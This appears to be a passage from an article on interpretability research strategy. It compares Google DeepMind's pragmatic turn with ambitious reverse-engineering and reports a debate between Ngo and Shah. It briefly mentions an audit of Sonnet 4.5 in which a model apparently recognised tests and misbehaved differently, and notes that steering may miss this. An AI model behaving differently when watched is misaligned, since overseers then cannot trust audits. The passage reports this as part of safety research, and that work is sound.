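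The two companies' changes of direction are useful evidence because both teams had invested heavily in the approach they are now moving away from. But the changes are not independent. The DeepMind researchers took their main example from Anthropic's audit, and Lindsey commented on a draft of their post. Both teams also work for companies that frequently release new models and need to audit them. Google DeepMind denies that pressure to prove itself useful to Google influenced its decision, and notes that people outside such companies had argued for much the same new direction.

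### The case for more ambitious research

A proxy task can lose its value once researchers try hard to succeed at it, as the lie detector shows. Google DeepMind advises researchers to keep checking how the task might differ from the real goal, to test their methods on new kinds of data, and to replace the task if it stops tracking the goal. This is good advice, but researchers can follow it only as far as they understand the real goal, and they have no future model to compare with. Barez and colleagues write that one of the field's open problems is how faithfully proxies represent their goals.

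Results may also fail to carry over to other models. The DeepMind team therefore suggests studying the most capable models available and being suspicious of results from toy models or small, old ones such as GPT-2 Small. It also suggests placing limits on researchers that imitate future conditions. For instance, to prepare for AI whose work no human can follow, a researcher might let only a weaker model see a current model's outputs.

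The team expects the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to today's language models. If they are very different, it argues, almost all experimental safety research will suffer, including most attempts at reverse-engineering. It also thinks the knowledge that carries over will mostly be about methods. The finding about known and unknown people and things mattered more as evidence that researchers can make discoveries with sparse autoencoders than for what it revealed about made-up facts.

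The strongest historical argument for ambitious research is that some of it proved useful in ways the researchers could not have planned. Orgad and colleagues mention induction heads, components that help a language model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in a text. Researchers discovered them while reverse-engineering language models, and the discovery later influenced the design of Mamba, a new type of network built to have a similar ability. Work on memory in language models also led to methods for editing facts. David Bau, whom Orgad and colleagues cite, defends curiosity-driven research on the grounds that nobody yet knows which techniques will be useful.

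Google DeepMind largely accepts this. Its members disagree about how much basic research the field should do, but they want some of it to continue. They think the next researcher to join the field will probably achieve more with practical work, because so many people already prefer to follow their curiosity. They admit that it is hard to tell whether too many people are working on complete reverse-engineering in particular.

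Researchers also have specific reasons to doubt that complete reverse-engineering is close. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of going away. Networks can compensate when a researcher disables a part, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. And an agent that uses tools over many steps is much harder to explain than a model that predicts one word.

The team goes too far, however, in saying that people should judge ambitious research by its practical results, like everything else. By that standard, the early work on memory in language models would have looked like a failure until someone built an editing method on it. Orgad and colleagues take a more defensible position. They want the field to track what its findings make possible, without requiring every study to have an immediate use.

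The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a more fundamental objection in the comments on the DeepMind post. He argued that asking how research will have an impact steers people away from important discoveries, and imagined Newton or Darwin trying to predict the uses of their theories before working them out. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work, and that not everyone agrees that substantially reducing the risk from AI requires a deep understanding of intelligence.

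Ngo then clarified that he wanted more scientific research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and that he did not consider pragmatic interpretability the worst offender. He and Shah still disagreed about whether engineering-style safety work reliably does more good than harm. No proxy task could settle this, because they disagree about how valuable it is to succeed at such tasks.

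A safety case can also require more than partial understanding. The DeepMind researchers think that networks contain some clear structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, much of which they are willing to leave unexplained. Partial understanding is enough to find a problem, as in the audit of Sonnet 4.5, but not to show that there isn't one. If the rate of misbehaviour in that audit had stayed at 0% after steering, the model might have been safe, or the steering vector might have missed the way the model recognised tests. Orgad and colleagues say that verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms is still largely unsolved, even for models whose internals anyone can inspect.
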